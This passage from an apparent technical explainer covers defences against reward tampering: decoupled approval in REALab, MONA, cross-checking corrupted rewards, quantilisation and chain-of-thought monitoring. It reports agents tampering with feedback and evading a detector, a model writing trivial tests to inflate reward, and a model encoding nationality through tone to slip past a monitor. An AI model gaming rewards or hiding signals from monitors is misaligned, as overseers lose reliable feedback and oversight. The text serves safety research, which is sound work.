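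Evaluators must also judge an action's long-term consequences from a description, often without seeing its effects. Decoupling makes this harder because the agent may never take the action they are judging.

### What happened in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested their method in REALab, the simulated world where feedback passes through movable blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

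| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, plus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the true reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidents. Decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the improvement came from replacing the reward with approval of each action. Decoupling addressed the remaining tampering, which occurred when the agent happened to pass a block. In a second pair of agents, which used a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

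The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not seen. However, an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. This failure resembles later results with language models.

These results come mostly from two training runs per method. The evaluator was a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumed accurate approval. It shows that decoupling can protect approval from corruption on its way to the agent, but it doesn't test whether people could give accurate approval.

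### Approving one step at a time

The approval agents in REALab didn't cross the room to reach a block, because training gave them no credit for rewards at later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this idea to language models. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its own reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA chooses it for

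r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to obtain undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and Hutter to prove that a MONA agent can gain by influencing its current state and reward but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

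In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 for the test-writing step, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The total reward is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 when training the test-writing step, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

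The model given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests, including sets in which every test had the same correct answer. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, with a score for each step, so grading each step is not enough if training also passes rewards from later steps back to earlier ones.

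In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality. Its decisions were better than they could have been without knowing nationality, and they got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

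The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes. The agent's task was to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking the camera with a box and pushing both in. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to do this, while the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published difference between the two methods with a neural-network policy.

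### Approval that depends on results

MONA works only if approval comes from a prediction rather than from what happens next. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide on each rewritten loan application and used the result as the approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this changed the frozen model's decision.

According to the MONA paper, the safest but most restrictive overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A more practical overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent. Developers could improve these predictions by hiring better forecasters or setting up a prediction market, but traders who noticed a hidden signal might keep it secret and bet on the reward it would bring. If the overseer runs the whole plan and scores the outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement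 learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* began to test approval learned by a model, which lies somewhere between these extremes.

*RLHS* proposes showing evaluators simulated consequences before they rate a response. This hindsight can correct an evaluator who would otherwise approve a bad purchase, but it also gives the agent a reason to shape the consequences the evaluator will see. Farquhar and colleagues instead prefer foresight for future systems more capable than people. For a single recommendation with a clear outcome, hindsight seems the better choice, because the agent has few later steps in which to influence what the evaluator sees.

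### The cost in performance

A policy that earns approval only for plans the overseer understands will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer relying on foresight would probably not have rewarded it.

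MONA can still do better than copying an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the value of letting the expert take over afterwards, the resulting policy earns at least as much task reward as the expert from every state. This requires only good judgements of single actions, even if the expert's own plan could be better.

The method doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as sycophancy. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Developers can divide the work into steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but shorter steps leave less room for planning that the overseer didn't anticipate.

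Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because they considered the risks limited, and advised more monitoring first. In July 2026, agents worked together against a scorer. This incident weakens the reason for waiting, although it doesn't show that MONA would have stopped them.

### Checking one state from another

The robot in the shower cannot check its false reward from outside the shower. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state from a different state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

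Their result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives the information, and that at most q places are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. With q = 1, three places are enough. If the robot is told in the shower that showering is worth 1, but in the kitchen and the hall that it is worth 0, at most one report can be wrong, so the true reward is 0. When these conditions hold, the agent's average loss per step falls towards zero over time.

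The source of the information affects how much can be checked. Stories can describe almost any situation, wherever they are told, and a supervisor in a secure laboratory can evaluate situations that occurred outside it. Watching what people do is less informative, because their actions mostly reveal preferences between situations they can soon reach. A clean machine that reruns a coding agent's finished program could serve the same purpose as the laboratory, if the agent cannot reach it. The occasional correct checks in the arithmetic experiments also relied on a source that the policy couldn't corrupt.

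Cross-checking reports from different places helps only if the errors are confined to some of those places. A person whom the agent has persuaded will give the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues note that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions, and they leave open the case where the agent's actions can change how the corruption works. Cross-checking therefore suits a faulty sensor better than an evaluator whose standards have changed.

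### Choosing among good options without taking the best

For tasks that offer no second source of feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor had proposed as a way to limit optimisation. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are n states, at most q of them corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that the list contains at least (1 − δ)n states. The chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)n), and any other choice earns at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

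δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average loss to 1 − (1 − √(q/n))². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step.

In the earlier example with 100 states and observed rewards from 0.01 to 1, two wrong readings made the agents lose 0.99 per step. The best threshold for a quantilising agent in that example is about 0.86. Fifteen states meet it and only one of them is misleading, so the agent loses about 0.14 on average. This average includes a one-in-fifteen chance of picking the misleading state and staying there permanently.

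Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave 0. Good tiles gave 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning algorithm earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the same agent earned 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.38. The method depends on good options outnumbering misleading ones. Occasional random actions are not a substitute for quantilising, because most of them may lead to the corrupt state.

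Accepting a score below the maximum sacrifices little reward only when honest work scores nearly as high as the exploit. In the boat race, going in circles earned about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent that accepted a score 20% lower could choose from many ways of winning. Tampering may offer a much larger bonus, and the lowest score the agent accepts would then have to be far below the maximum to include honest behaviour.

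Repeated rounds of training weaken the protection. In the earlier model of a rare trigger, 1% of outputs contain the trigger and always pass, while honest attempts pass 30% of the time, so only about 3% of passing outputs contain the trigger. But if developers repeatedly train the policy to imitate its passing outputs, the odds of the trigger more than triple each round. After four rounds, 55% of outputs contain it, assuming honest attempts don't improve.

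Like quantilisation, the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model limits optimisation. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from the reference model is not directly related to how dangerous a behaviour is or how hard it is to supervise. They also point out that developers would struggle to choose the right quantile for quantilisation. Everitt and colleagues' general version of quantilisation, for tasks where the agent can't stay in a good state, needs too much computation to be practical.

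### Showing evaluators more

Showing evaluators more of what the agent does helps when they would otherwise have to guess. In the CUDA example, evaluators who saw every command would judge each behaviour at its true value, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding failures or by sacrificing some of that value to prove that nothing went wrong. Modelling evaluators' beliefs helps compensate for an incomplete record, so a fuller record leaves less to model.

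Something other than the agent has to make and keep the record. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 that recommend keeping agents' transcripts in unalterable form, such as in write-once storage. Such storage prevents later changes to an entry but doesn't ensure that the entry was true when written. Evaluators also need time to read the record, which the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study lacked.

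### Keeping some evidence out of the reward

Developers can show evaluators more information without using all of it for training. The same guidelines recommend not showing automated graders a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, so that this reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

Suppose tampering earns 3.5, and a grader deducts 3 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a plan to tamper. A model that states its plan earns 0.5, and one that tampers without mentioning it earns 3.5. If the grader can't see the reasoning, both earn 3.5, so the reward doesn't directly favour hiding the plan, but it doesn't discourage tampering either. Someone still has to read the reasoning and repair the task, or penalise the tampering based on other evidence. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

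*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that, during training and before deployment, the company now measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour. In OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to reduce this reliability meaningfully, though an overall result can hide a decline on particular tasks.

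Companies can also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders scored the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Leaving reasoning ungraded may not prevent hidden signals. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The model still conveyed nationality through its tone without naming it. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The hidden signal therefore didn't require a penalty.

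The methods can complement each other because they rely on different assumptions. For example, a detector discourages the tampering it recognises, while decoupled approval reduces the gain from tampering that the detector misses.

| Method | Corruption it addresses | What it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Tampering with scores by the executed action | Independent draws, and a shift that is the same for every proposal | Misleading proposals and evaluators' existing biases |
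| Approval of single steps (MONA) | Preparing to exploit or influence later feedback | Predictions that don't depend on actual outcomes | One-step hacks, and good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Cross-checking | False readings tied to particular states | A safe source, or more than 2q sources when at most q are corrupt | Errors shared by all sources, such as a persuaded evaluator |
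| Quantilisation | Rare states with inflated rewards | Many more good options than misleading ones | Common exploits, and some lost performance |
| Fuller records | Hidden failures and costly display | Records outside the agent's control and time to read them | Biased standards, wrong forecasts and overlooked details |
| Evidence kept out of the reward | Direct pressure to hide signs of corruption | Reasoning that remains informative, and people who act on it | The corruption itself, until someone removes its cause |
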